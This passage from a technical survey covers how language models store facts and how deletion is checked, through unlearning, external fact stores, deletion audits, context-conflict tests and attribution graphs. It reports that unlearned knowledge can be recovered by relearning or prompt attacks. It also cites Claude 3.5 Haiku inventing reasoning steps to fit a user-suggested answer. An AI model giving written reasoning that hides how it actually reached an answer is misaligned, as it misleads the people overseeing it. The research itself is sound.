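$$\mathrm{TR} = \frac{P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}}$$

The exponents adjust for the length of each answer, and a ratio above 1 counts as recall. An article's sinks were turned off and replaced with those of the most similar article, and the result was compared with a model trained without the article.

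Facts that the comparison model could not recall also disappeared from the other model when its sinks were off. Facts that the comparison model could infer from other articles survived in both models, as did facts stated in several articles. Two ordinary unlearning methods damaged related facts roughly as fast as the facts they were meant to remove.

A second model, trained on web text and the seven *Harry Potter* books, gave stronger evidence. With the books' sinks turned off, it matched a model that had not been trained on the books on prediction loss, factual questions and resistance to prompts designed to extract the text. It also relearned the books at about the same speed as that model learned them. Further training reversed ordinary unlearning within ten steps.

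Turning off the sinks does not delete anything from the model's files. Anyone who has the weights and can select the right sinks can turn the knowledge back on. The experiments show that the rest of the network doesn't contain this knowledge, so it can be deleted permanently. To do that, the operator would have to set the sinks' weights to zero, but other articles use the same neurons. Each permanent deletion would remove a random eightieth of the pool, so 80 deletions would destroy about 63 per cent of it.

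The method also removes sources rather than facts. Merkel's birthplace probably appears in many articles, so deleting the article about her would leave it in the shared neurons. The method also can't easily handle a request that doesn't match the sources chosen before training.

### When an attempt at recovery fails

Failing to extract a fact from a model doesn't prove that the fact has been erased, because a method no one tried might still recover it. RMU withstood the output, probability and probe tests in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025), yet the RMU model that Shilov and colleagues tested relearned biology with about a seventh of the text that a filtered model needed. The two studies used different models, so their results don't contradict each other, but passing output, probability and probe tests doesn't guarantee that a model will resist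 relearning.

A failed attempt to recover deleted facts is more informative if the same procedure can recover similar facts from a model whose developers deliberately hid them. Without this check, the attempt may have failed because the facts are gone or because the procedure is too weak to find them.

The best evidence that a fact has been erased is that the edited model matches a model that never learned it. Both should give the answer similar probabilities under many wordings, and decoding the answer from their internal representations should work equally badly. Training on related facts should not make either model produce the answer, and both should learn the topic at the same speed. A match on these tests holds only for the amount of training tested. Eventual recovery of the fact proves little, because a model trained without the material would also learn it from enough relevant text.

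Training a second large model just to check a deletion is usually too expensive. Researchers can instead train a model on invented facts, delete them, and compare the result with the model from before that training. But a fact learned from two dozen sentences may be much easier to erase than Merkel's birthplace, which probably appears thousands of times in a language model's training data.

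## Systems with a separate store for facts

Designers can try to keep facts out of a model's weights by giving the system a separate store, such as a database, and training the model to look facts up there. People can then read, correct or delete an entry directly, without searching the weights for it. This gives them control only if the model relies on the store, and it may still learn some facts in its weights or guess them. Placing documents in an ordinary model's prompt has the same problem, because the model's weights also hold facts.

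### Training a model to look facts up

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, built small models of this kind, now called Limited Memory Language Models (LMLMs). GPT-4o marked the facts in a sample of documents, and the researchers trained a smaller model on these annotations to mark facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produced a database of 54.6 million fact triples and a copy of the text with a lookup before each fact. For example, a sentence about Napoleon's birth contains a lookup for "Napoleon" and "Birth Date", then the date the database returns, then the date again as part of the original sentence.

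The LMLM learns to predict all of this text except the returned values. If $V$ is the set of positions that hold those values and the markers that close each lookup, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t \notin V} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Storing the date in its weights does not help the model before the database supplies the date. The model must predict the date when it recurs in the sentence, but it can copy it from the lookup, so there is little error to train the weights on.

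If an LMLM were asked for Merkel's mother tongue, it would write a marker that opens a lookup, followed by her name and a relation such as "native language". A separate program turns this query into a vector and finds the stored triple with the most similar vector. If the cosine similarity is at least 0.6, the program inserts the triple's value, "German", and the model continues writing. Otherwise, the program inserts "unknown". Exact matching would often fail because the database contains 8.5 million different relation names.

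A reference source supported 31.9 per cent of the claims in biographies written by an LMLM with 382 million parameters. The figure was 14.0 per cent for a standard model of the same size and training text, and 34.0 per cent for Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times as large. Zhao and colleagues also tested deletion on a benchmark of invented authors. After they removed some authors' entries from the database, a statistical test could not distinguish the model from one that had never trained on those authors, and its other abilities did not decline.

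### Scores with the lookup blocked

Some facts remained in the weights. On T-REx, a set of sentences that are each missing a fact, the same LMLM scored 58.1 per cent with its database and 38.5 per cent without it. The standard model scored 52.0 per cent. The LMLM probably guessed some of its correct answers without the database. In one item, the missing word is "actor", in a sentence describing Jaideep Sahni as an Indian actor, and a model could guess that word without having read about him.

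*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the written query with a vector. When the model writes the marker for a lookup, its last-layer activation at that position becomes the query, and the index returns the text stored under the most similar vector. The table gives percentage scores for 360-million-parameter models trained on Wikipedia.

| Test | Standard model | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM, lookup blocked |
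|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, general questions | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| PopQA, questions including obscure subjects | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| SimpleQA, difficult questions | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| T-REx, sentence completion | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| FactScore, claims in biographies | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

Feldman and colleagues take the large drops in the last column as evidence that training moved facts out of the weights, but the standard model's scores make this less clear. On the three question sets, Co-LMLM without lookups does about as well as a standard model of its size, so those drops mainly show how much the store adds. T-REx is better evidence, because Co-LMLM without lookups scores 19 points below the standard model. On biographies, Co-LMLM scores higher than the standard model even without lookups.

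### Which stores a person can read

Other designs add a store to improve performance, without trying to make it readable. A trainable memory layer contains a large table of learned key and value vectors. The model computes a query vector, finds the best-matching keys and adds a mixture of their values to the residual stream. This resembles the description of an MLP layer as a memory with one entry per neuron, except that a memory layer uses only a few entries at a time.

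Engram, from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University, finds entries by their spelling instead. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, take the last few tokens at each position, ignore differences such as capital letters, and feed the result to several hash functions. Each function converts it into a row number in a table of learned vectors. Joined together, the rows form one vector $e_t$. A gate then decides how much of it to use, given the residual stream vector $h_t$ of width $d$:

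$$\alpha_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h_t) \cdot \mathrm{norm}(W_K e_t)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \tilde v_t = \alpha_t\, W_V e_t$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the stored vector doesn't suit the context, the gate can fall close to 0. The model adds $\tilde v_t$ to the residual stream. This description omits a step that mixes neighbouring positions.

Engram could supply a vector for Merkel's whole name at the token "kel", while an ordinary model has to assemble one over several layers. A model with Engram and 27 billion parameters scored 3.4 points higher on the MMLU exam and 5.0 points higher on a set of reasoning tasks than a model that had the same size and used the same amount of computation. Cheng and colleagues think reasoning improved because the early layers no longer have to reconstruct fixed phrases.

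| Store | How the system finds an entry | What the entry contains |
|---|---|---|
| LMLM database | Written query with an entity and a relation | Text |
| Co-LMLM index | Vector computed by the model | Text, with a link to its source |
| Memory layer | Vector computed by the model | Learned vector |
| Engram | Hash of the last few tokens | Learned vector |

Only the LMLM database lets a person read both the query and the result. In Co-LMLM, a person can read the result but not the query. Engram's addresses are predictable, so a person can work out which rows a name uses, but those rows contain numbers rather than a statement about Merkel. Unrelated phrases can also share a row, and nothing in Engram's training stops the rest of the model from learning the same facts.

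A readable store also makes it possible to see that a fact is missing. In *Route to Remember*, Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small sets of added weights to store facts about individual users. Models with these weights answered more questions correctly than a text-retrieval system, but they could not detect when a fact had never been recorded and tended to produce a made-up answer instead.

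### Three states of a database

Deleting an entry from a readable store is easy, but the model may still give the old answer. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (Raeesi and Roed, 2026) tested where such answers come from. Raeesi and Roed ran the released 382-million-parameter LMLM with the database intact, with the fact deleted but lookup still on, and with the fact deleted and lookup off.

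For a fact $f$ with the object $o$, let $Y_{\text{on}}(f)$ and $Y_{\text{off}}(f)$ be the model's answers after deletion, with lookup on and off. Leakage $L$ and retrieval-mediated correctness $R$ are

$$L(f) = \mathbb{1}\left[Y_{\text{off}}(f) = o\right], \qquad R(f) = \mathbb{1}\left[Y_{\text{on}}(f) = o \;\text{ and }\; Y_{\text{off}}(f) \neq o\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Leakage means the model gives the deleted answer without the database. Retrieval-mediated correctness means it gives that answer only with the database, even though the entry has been deleted.

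The audit covered 12,228 deletions, counting each of 2,038 facts six times, once for each wording of the prompt. The model leaked the answer in 14 cases, or 0.11 per cent. Many more answers survived when lookup stayed on, and the rate depended on what else the database contained.

| Database | Contents | Answers surviving deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Released | Facts from the original LMLM database | 0.7 |
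| Base | One plain entry per fact | 3.7 |
| Alias | Facts stored only under alternative names | 6.2 |
| Collision | Extra entries with the same subject but another answer | 7.2 |
| Noise | Extra entries that lead to the same answer in other words | 13.6 |

### How a deleted capital comes back

One of the Noise databases contains the triple (United States, Capital, Washington, D.C.). While the entry is there, a lookup for the capital of the United States should match it almost exactly and return the right answer.

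Raeesi and Roed's procedure then deletes this entry, along with any other whose subject, relation and object are all known aliases of the originals. It keeps (Government of United States, Seat of Government, Washington, D.C.) because a country's government is not an alias of the country. The model can still send the same query as before. The query's vector is now closest to the remaining entry's vector, so the lookup returns "Washington, D.C." and the model repeats it.

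With lookup off, the model can use only its weights. Raeesi and Roed report just the middle output for this fact, but with lookup off the model leaked only 2 of the 1,080 answers tested on that database. If it didn't leak this one either, then $L = 0$ and $R = 1$.

In the Collision database, the closest remaining entry gave the largest city in the United States, and the model answered "New York City". For France, the same mistake would have produced the right answer, since Paris is both the capital and the largest city. Near neighbours may become a bigger problem in large stores. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) describes a similar system and lists as a limitation that more entries compete for each query as the store grows.

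The audit's settings probably made survival more common than it would be in the original system. When no entry reached the similarity threshold of 0.6, the program returned the nearest one instead of "unknown".

Other choices lowered the averages. The model could answer almost nothing from three of the twelve purpose-built databases even when they were intact, so deleting facts from those three, which account for nearly a quarter of all the cases, tested very little. The 13.6 per cent for Noise combines about 35 per cent for countries with zero for politicians, one of those three. For direct questions about countries, 46 per cent of the answers survived.

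The leakage figure may also understate what the model retains, because it counts only exact matches. In one database of countries, when the model was asked to continue a sentence without lookup, its replies contained on average 18 per cent of the words in the right answers. None of these replies counted as leakage, because each contained other words or only part of the answer. The 38.5 per cent that Zhao and colleagues measured without a database came from a looser test that accepted the right word anywhere among the first five. The audit is good evidence that this LMLM seldom states a deleted fact exactly without its database, but weaker evidence that its weights contain no trace of the fact.

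### The best score without the intended path

A score with the store switched off is easier to interpret when compared with the best score any system could reach without the store. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) calculated such a best score for a small language model whose parts can exchange information only through a shared channel, or workspace. The design comes from a theory of consciousness, but the method applies to any system with an intended path for information.

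One module in the model reads records of who holds each object, and another reads records of where each person is. Answering "Where is the football?" requires both sets of records. Switching off the channel between the modules leaves the answering module with only the question and its own records. With that information, the best possible guesser would get 271 of 512 such questions right in one set of puzzles and 238 in the other.

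With the channel on, the four main models answered between 490 and 508 correctly. The channel must have carried information from the other module, because no system could be expected to do that well without it. With the channel off, the models answered only 108 to 137 correctly. This drop exaggerates how much the task requires the channel, because a good guesser would have lost much less, and these models had never learned to guess well without the channel.

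### Replacing the message

Switching off a channel can't show what it carried. The other module might send the name of the person holding the football, which the answering module then looks up, or it might send the finished answer. In both cases, the model would fail without the channel.

He and Wu separated these cases by replacing the message. In the original puzzle, Jeff has the football with him in the room, and Bill is in the hospital. They inserted a message from another puzzle, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. A model that ignores the message should still output "room", one that passes on a finished answer should output "kitchen", and one that combines Bill's name from the message with its own records should output "hospital". The main models gave the combined answer in 97.2 per cent of 2,048 cases.

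Two other models, identical except for their training data, answered nearly every question correctly with the channel and failed without it. In tests that replaced the message, one model passed on the finished answer in 511 of 512 cases, and the other combined the information in all 512.

Replacing a message can also reveal a path that zeroing the channel would miss. Two models given a second route between the modules lost only 22 and 6 of 512 answers when the shared channel was zeroed. But replacing messages changed 76 and 134 answers to the combined one, while random noise of the same size changed 3 and 2. Both models were therefore using the channel, even though they could produce most of their answers without it.

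### A stored word that a model can't reason with

A store can supply the right word without giving the model a fact it can use. Jumle (2026) tested this in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, using steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's residual stream to change its behaviour. The system records how a sentence such as "My dog's name is Pepper" changes the model's late-layer activations, averages the change into one vector, and files it under the conversation's topic. When the topic comes up in a later conversation, the system adds the vector back.

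Jumle tried this with 12 facts about a user in two Qwen3.5 models. The logit lens ranked the fact's word in the top ten only in roughly the last sixth of the layers, so the vector mostly stored a word to output. At best, 15 per cent of the smaller model's replies and 12 per cent of the larger one's used the fact correctly and coherently, compared with 96 to 98 per cent when the fact was in the prompt. At higher strength, most replies repeated a word over and over, as in "I Pepper Pepper Pepper".

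The memory never improved yes-or-no answers that depended on the fact, such as whether the dog was called Pepper or Max. Jumle's explanation is that attention works out what a sentence in the prompt means for each new question, whereas a stored vector always adds the same average effect. Twelve facts are a small sample, but the gap is very large and appears in both models.

### Testing an intended route

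Together, these methods give a general test of whether a system gets a fact from its store. For Merkel's mother tongue, the tester would first delete the entry and any others that imply the answer. Deletion alone is a weak test, because a model could still guess "German" from her surname.

Substitution is more informative. If the tester changes the entry to "Swedish", a model that uses the store should answer "Swedish", while one that relies on its weights or her surname should still answer "German". The change should also affect answers to questions that depend on the fact, such as whether she grew up speaking the main language of Stockholm. Otherwise the system may only be repeating the stored word, as in Jumle's experiment.

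The tester would then compare the system's score when using its store with the best score a bypass could reach. If the system's score is higher, the store must be contributing. The tester would also disable the lookup. If the system still scores better than guessing, some facts are probably reaching it another way. Raeesi and Roed deleted facts and disabled the lookup, but they did not substitute new facts or estimate the best score a bypass could reach.

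He and Wu could calculate that score because they knew every path through their model and every puzzle it could be given. Nobody can calculate it for a model trained on Wikipedia. The closest practical substitute is probably a model of the same size trained on the same text without the facts in question.

A passing result would hold only for the facts, wordings and settings tested. The weights might still contain a fact that ordinary questions don't bring out but a little retraining would, as happened with many unlearned models. Disabling the lookup might also disrupt the model in other ways, because an LMLM learns to state facts just after a lookup, and blocking the lookup creates text unlike its training data.

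The system might also skip its store in ordinary use. Feldman and colleagues found that forcing a lookup before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points, so their model does not always look up a fact when it should. The store itself may also contain errors. If the program that annotated Wikipedia recorded the wrong language for Merkel, an LMLM that worked as intended would repeat the mistake, though a person could trace it to a single entry and correct it.

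## Which route an ordinary model takes to an answer

Most language models have no separate store for facts. When developers want a model to rely on particular documents, they usually have a search program copy the relevant ones into the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model can still answer from its weights, so a correct answer may not depend on the documents. It is similarly unclear how a model answered a question that combines two facts, because it can sometimes reach the answer without using both.

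### Changing the document

Suppose a prompt contains a biography saying that Angela Merkel's mother tongue is German, then asks what her mother tongue is. A conflict test changes "German" to "Swedish" in the biography and checks whether the answer comes from the biography or the model's weights. This applies the substitution step of the test for systems with a fact store to a prompt.

Whether a model answers from memory or from a document it is given depends heavily on the document. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several earlier experiments. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped the answer in a passage for another name, and models kept the memorised answer 47 per cent of the time. In 2024, Xie, Zhang and colleagues used fluent passages that argued for the new answer, and models followed them 96 per cent of the time. More recently, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2 per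 cent on questions that called for its own knowledge, but 33.7 per cent when the prompt contained a plausible text that contradicted that knowledge. A percentage for how often a model uses its documents therefore means little unless the kind of document and question is also given.

A conflict test also shows only which source prevails when the two disagree. Suppose the model gives the answer with the highest score, the document adds 2 to whatever answer it states, and the weights add 3 to "German". With the altered biography, "German" wins by 3 to 2, and a tester might conclude that the model doesn't use documents. But with the original biography, "German" scores 5, and either source alone would have been enough to produce that answer.

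Deleting the sentence about Merkel's language and running the model again shows whether it can answer without that sentence. Replacing Merkel with an invented person shows whether the model can read the answer from the document when its weights contain nothing about the subject.

### Attention heads that switch roles

In 2023, Yu and colleagues identified some attention heads that promote the answer in the prompt and others that promote the memorised answer. If these roles were fixed, a monitor could use the heads to detect which source the model was using.

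Li and colleagues tested this in 2025 with the ParaConflict benchmark. According to the summary of their results in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), "context heads" and "memory heads" can exchange roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. The effect of changing several heads together also isn't always the sum of their separate effects. A monitor built on one set of prompts could therefore misidentify the source of an answer when the prompts are slightly different.

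### Training that stops a model reading its prompt

Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, ran a conflict test in which they knew exactly what the model had memorised. They invented 1,600 identifiers, gave each a five-digit code, and trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to recall the codes. Training changed only small sets of added weights, called adapters. Different versions had adapters on the attention weights that determine which positions the model attends to, on those that determine what information it takes from them, on the MLP layers, or on all of these.

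When every training example used the same wording, the model recalled the codes only when prompted with that wording. If a differently worded prompt supplied a conflicting code, the model never answered with the memorised one. Liang and colleagues then trained new versions on 53 wordings, which made recall much less dependent on phrasing.

| Part trained on 53 wordings | Recalls memorised codes (%) | Reads codes from the prompt (%) |
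|---|---|---|
| Attention, where to look | 12 | 95 |
| Attention, what to bring back | 53 | 53 |
| MLP layers | 100 | 0 |
| All of these | 100 | 0 |

Liang and colleagues call the zeros "context deafness". Their training made this effect more likely, because no example required the model to read a code from the prompt, and a tenth of the examples began with an irrelevant sentence. The model could therefore always ignore other text without penalty. Developers of retrieval systems usually train models to use the text they are given. The experiment shows that storing facts firmly in the weights can stop a model from using context, but not how often this happens in practice.

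When the prompt and the weights gave different codes, the model's output often matched neither in full. About 77 per cent of first digits matched the memorised code, but by the fifth digit agreement was close to chance. The model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible digits, stayed flat, so the model was as confident when mixing the two sources as when it started.

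They also looked for a warning sign in the activations. For each memorised identifier $i$, they averaged the last-layer vectors from several wordings to get a centre $m_i$. The margin of a new prompt $x$ is the distance from its vector $h(x)$ to the nearest centre:

$$\delta(x) = \min_i \lVert h(x) - m_i \rVert$$

A threshold on the margin caught every answer the model invented for identifiers it had never learned, without rejecting any correct answers. A threshold on entropy that caught them all would also have rejected 99.5 per cent of correct answers. The margin also separated right from wrong answers perfectly on 196 ordinary factual questions put to the model without adapters, scoring 1.000 compared with 0.622 for entropy and 0.5 for chance.

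The margin was much less useful for conflicts, scoring below 0.75. In 96 per cent of these cases, the nearest centre belonged to the right identifier, because the model had memorised its code. The margin indicates whether the weights contain something about the subject, not whether the answer came from them.

### Correct citations

Many retrieval systems cite a passage for each claim. Checking that the passage supports the claim doesn't show that the model got its answer from the passage. The model could recall "German" from its weights and then find the sentence in the biography that agrees with it. The citation would be correct, but the model would have given the same answer without the document.

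*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence of something similar in written reasoning. In one case, a user suggested an answer to a problem, and Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from it, inventing an intermediate value that would lead to it. The suggested answer determined the written steps, although they looked like the reason for it.

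To test a citation, a researcher can change the cited passage, leave the others alone and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the passage affected the answer. If it doesn't, the model may have relied on information stored in its weights, or another passage may have contained the same information. Removing all the passages that support the answer would help distinguish these explanations.

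### Two ways from Dallas to Austin

A model could complete the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" by combining two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. It could also reach that answer by linking Dallas directly to Austin, because the two names often appear together in text, much as BERT linked an Italian-sounding name to the Italian language.

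Attribution graphs are diagrams of the steps a model might have taken to reach its output on one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build them with a type of transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. They replace the model's neurons with these features and add error terms to make up the difference, so the replacement model gives exactly the same output on that prompt. They also hold the attention patterns fixed at those from the original run.

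With attention fixed, the influence of an earlier feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is its activation times a weight, and these influences add up to the total input $h_t$:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

The sum also includes influences from the prompt's tokens and the error terms. In a made-up example, a feature that promotes "Austin" receives 2 from a Texas feature, 1.5 from a feature for naming capitals and 0.5 directly from a Dallas feature. Its total input is 4. Half of that comes through the Texas feature and an eighth comes directly from the Dallas feature. A real graph gives a value for each such connection.

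A full graph can have millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the weaker ones. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and reduces the explained behaviour by 20 per cent. They then group features with similar roles by hand.

### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so both routes contributed to the answer.

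A graph describes the replacement model, so "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" tested the graph's predictions in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model output something that wasn't a capital.

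They then found California features in a prompt that mentioned Oakland. In the original Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Like the Jacobian-lens swap of France for China, this is good evidence that the model looks up the capital from its representation of the place. A model that relied only on a direct link from Dallas would still have answered "Austin".

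The swap does not measure how much the direct link contributes in an ordinary run. Researchers choose how strongly to suppress one set of features and activate another, and a strong enough change could outweigh a direct link that normally matters. Some replacements that weren't US states worked only with a stronger change. The direct link alone might also have been enough to produce "Austin". To find out, researchers would have to suppress the Texas features and leave that link intact.

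*ADAG* (2026) cites very similar results from other researchers, who found the two-step route in Llama 3.1 8B and a second closed model. These results make it less likely that the route is peculiar to Haiku, but they concern the same kind of question.

### What the graphs leave out

An attribution graph covers only part of the computation, even for a single prompt. In one example from an 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61 per cent of the influence on the output back to the words of the prompt. The rest came from unexplained error terms. Without the error terms, the replacement model's most likely next word matched the original's on only half of a varied set of prompts.

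A replacement model may give the right output but compute it differently from the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later but grew further apart with each layer after that. This matters for the Dallas example because a two-step route has to pass through several layers.

Because attention is held fixed, a graph also leaves out why the model attended to a particular word. It can show only that information moved from that word to another. This is a serious gap when an answer comes from a document, since most of what the model has to do is choose the right passage. For the altered biography, the graph might show only that the model output "Swedish" because the prompt contained "Swedish".

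Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, partly filled this gap by breaking each attention score down into pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to. In their simplest example, a prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", partly because features for the name of an aunt or uncle are active at both the earlier "Sally" and the final "Aunt". When the researchers removed that feature from the earlier "Sally" for a selected 3 to 10 per cent of heads, the model instead predicted common names for aunts.

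This traces an answer to its source in the prompt, as an audit of a retrieval system would need to do. However, the weights hold no alternative to Sally's name, so the example doesn't show what determines whether a model answers from the prompt or from its weights. In this method, influences through MLP layers also no longer simply add up, which makes its explanations more specific to each prompt.

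### Questions that block the shortcut

Researchers can write questions for which a direct link is unlikely to exist, instead of tracing the route. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, exclude questions whose first subject and final answer might have appeared together in the training data. One of their examples of a question that fails this standard is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could easily guess the United States, the correct answer, because Johansson is American. The Dallas question would also fail this standard.

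Testing models on invented facts rules out such links more firmly. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes models that learned pairs of invented facts, with the two facts in each pair learned separately. The models answered questions about each fact well, and could combine the two when allowed to write out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance at combining them. But models may be less able to combine facts learned in brief extra training than facts that appeared throughout their original training.

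Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, combined real facts into unlikely questions, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Always giving the most common answer would score under 5 per cent. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 answered 9.7 per cent of the two-step questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent of them and 34 per cent of the three-step ones when the numbers 1 to 300 followed the question, which gave it more positions to compute at. Without those numbers, it scored 46 and 18 per cent. These results date from January 2026 and are now mainly of historical interest.

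In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (October 2026) published a test that also compares the two sources of facts. They built chains of real facts from Wikidata and removed any chain with a direct link between entities more than one step apart. They tested each model only on chains in which it knew every fact. The table gives the range for three open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, answering without written reasoning.

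| Source of the facts | Two steps (%) | Six steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 37–64 | 2–6 |
| Prompt only, with invented names | 100 | 4–29 |
| Prompt and weights, with real names | – | 36–71 |

The two-step results show that even recent models often fail to combine two facts that they can recall separately. One likely reason is that a model retrieves the intermediate fact too late. If "Texas" appears only after the layers that could supply its capital, an ordinary transformer can't run those layers again without first outputting the word. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also cites evidence that higher layers often fail to use the intermediate fact even when it is present.

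In the last row, at six steps, models did much better with real names than with invented ones, although the prompt stated every fact in both cases. They were probably also using information stored in their weights. They may have recalled the missing steps or guessed from familiar associations, since two entities can appear together in many texts without a direct link in Wikidata.

### GPT-6 Astra

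A newer OpenAI model can chain more facts in this way. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) wrote 24 questions and asked GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol each one at least 20 times, with reasoning switched off. One question asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's airport is named after the inventor, and successive versions of the question identify that capital less and less directly.

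| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100 | 30 |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 |

All four versions have the same answer, so Astra should have done about equally well on each if it had simply associated airports, inventors and elements with that answer. The falling scores suggest that it worked through the added steps at least some of the time. The study was informal and covered a few questions, and the scores can't show which steps Astra took on a given attempt.

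Astra's design may explain the improvement. It is reportedly a looped transformer, which feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block without writing any text (Fortune, *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture*, 2026). A fact retrieved on one pass could then be the starting point for a lookup on the next. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) studies such models as a way to overcome the failure to combine stored facts. Subramani thinks looping is a plausible cause, whereas OpenAI attributes the gain to a more intelligent model. In either case, Astra needs to write down fewer steps than an older model, so its written output reveals less about its route.

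### From one prompt to every prompt

For a single prompt, a successful swap can show that an intermediate fact influences the answer, and a conflict test can show that the model can follow its document. Neither result necessarily holds for other prompts. Ameisen and colleagues looked at twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature for that word that was active in all twelve, so a researcher who had identified the relevant feature in one prompt could miss the same step in another.

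Tracing also takes time and often fails. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When the method worked, they usually needed one to two hours to understand a graph, before any follow-up tests. ADAG automates the grouping and description of features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tests a graph's features on four or five similar prompts about other entities. Both could make tracing much faster, but neither can recover what the graph leaves out.

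Conflict tests are cheap enough to run on thousands of prompts, so they can estimate how often a system ignores its documents. Even a perfect result leaves room for many failures. If a tester samples $n$ prompts at random and finds no failures, the highest failure rate $p$ that is still reasonably likely, at the usual 95 per cent level, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

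With 3,000 prompts, the limit is 0.1 per cent. A system that answers a million questions a day could still take the wrong route on a thousand of them. The calculation assumes that the test always identifies the route correctly and that the sample resembles what users ask. A conflict test can't fully meet either condition, because it has to change the documents. Users' questions also shift over time, and every update to the model or its documents makes the old sample less relevant.
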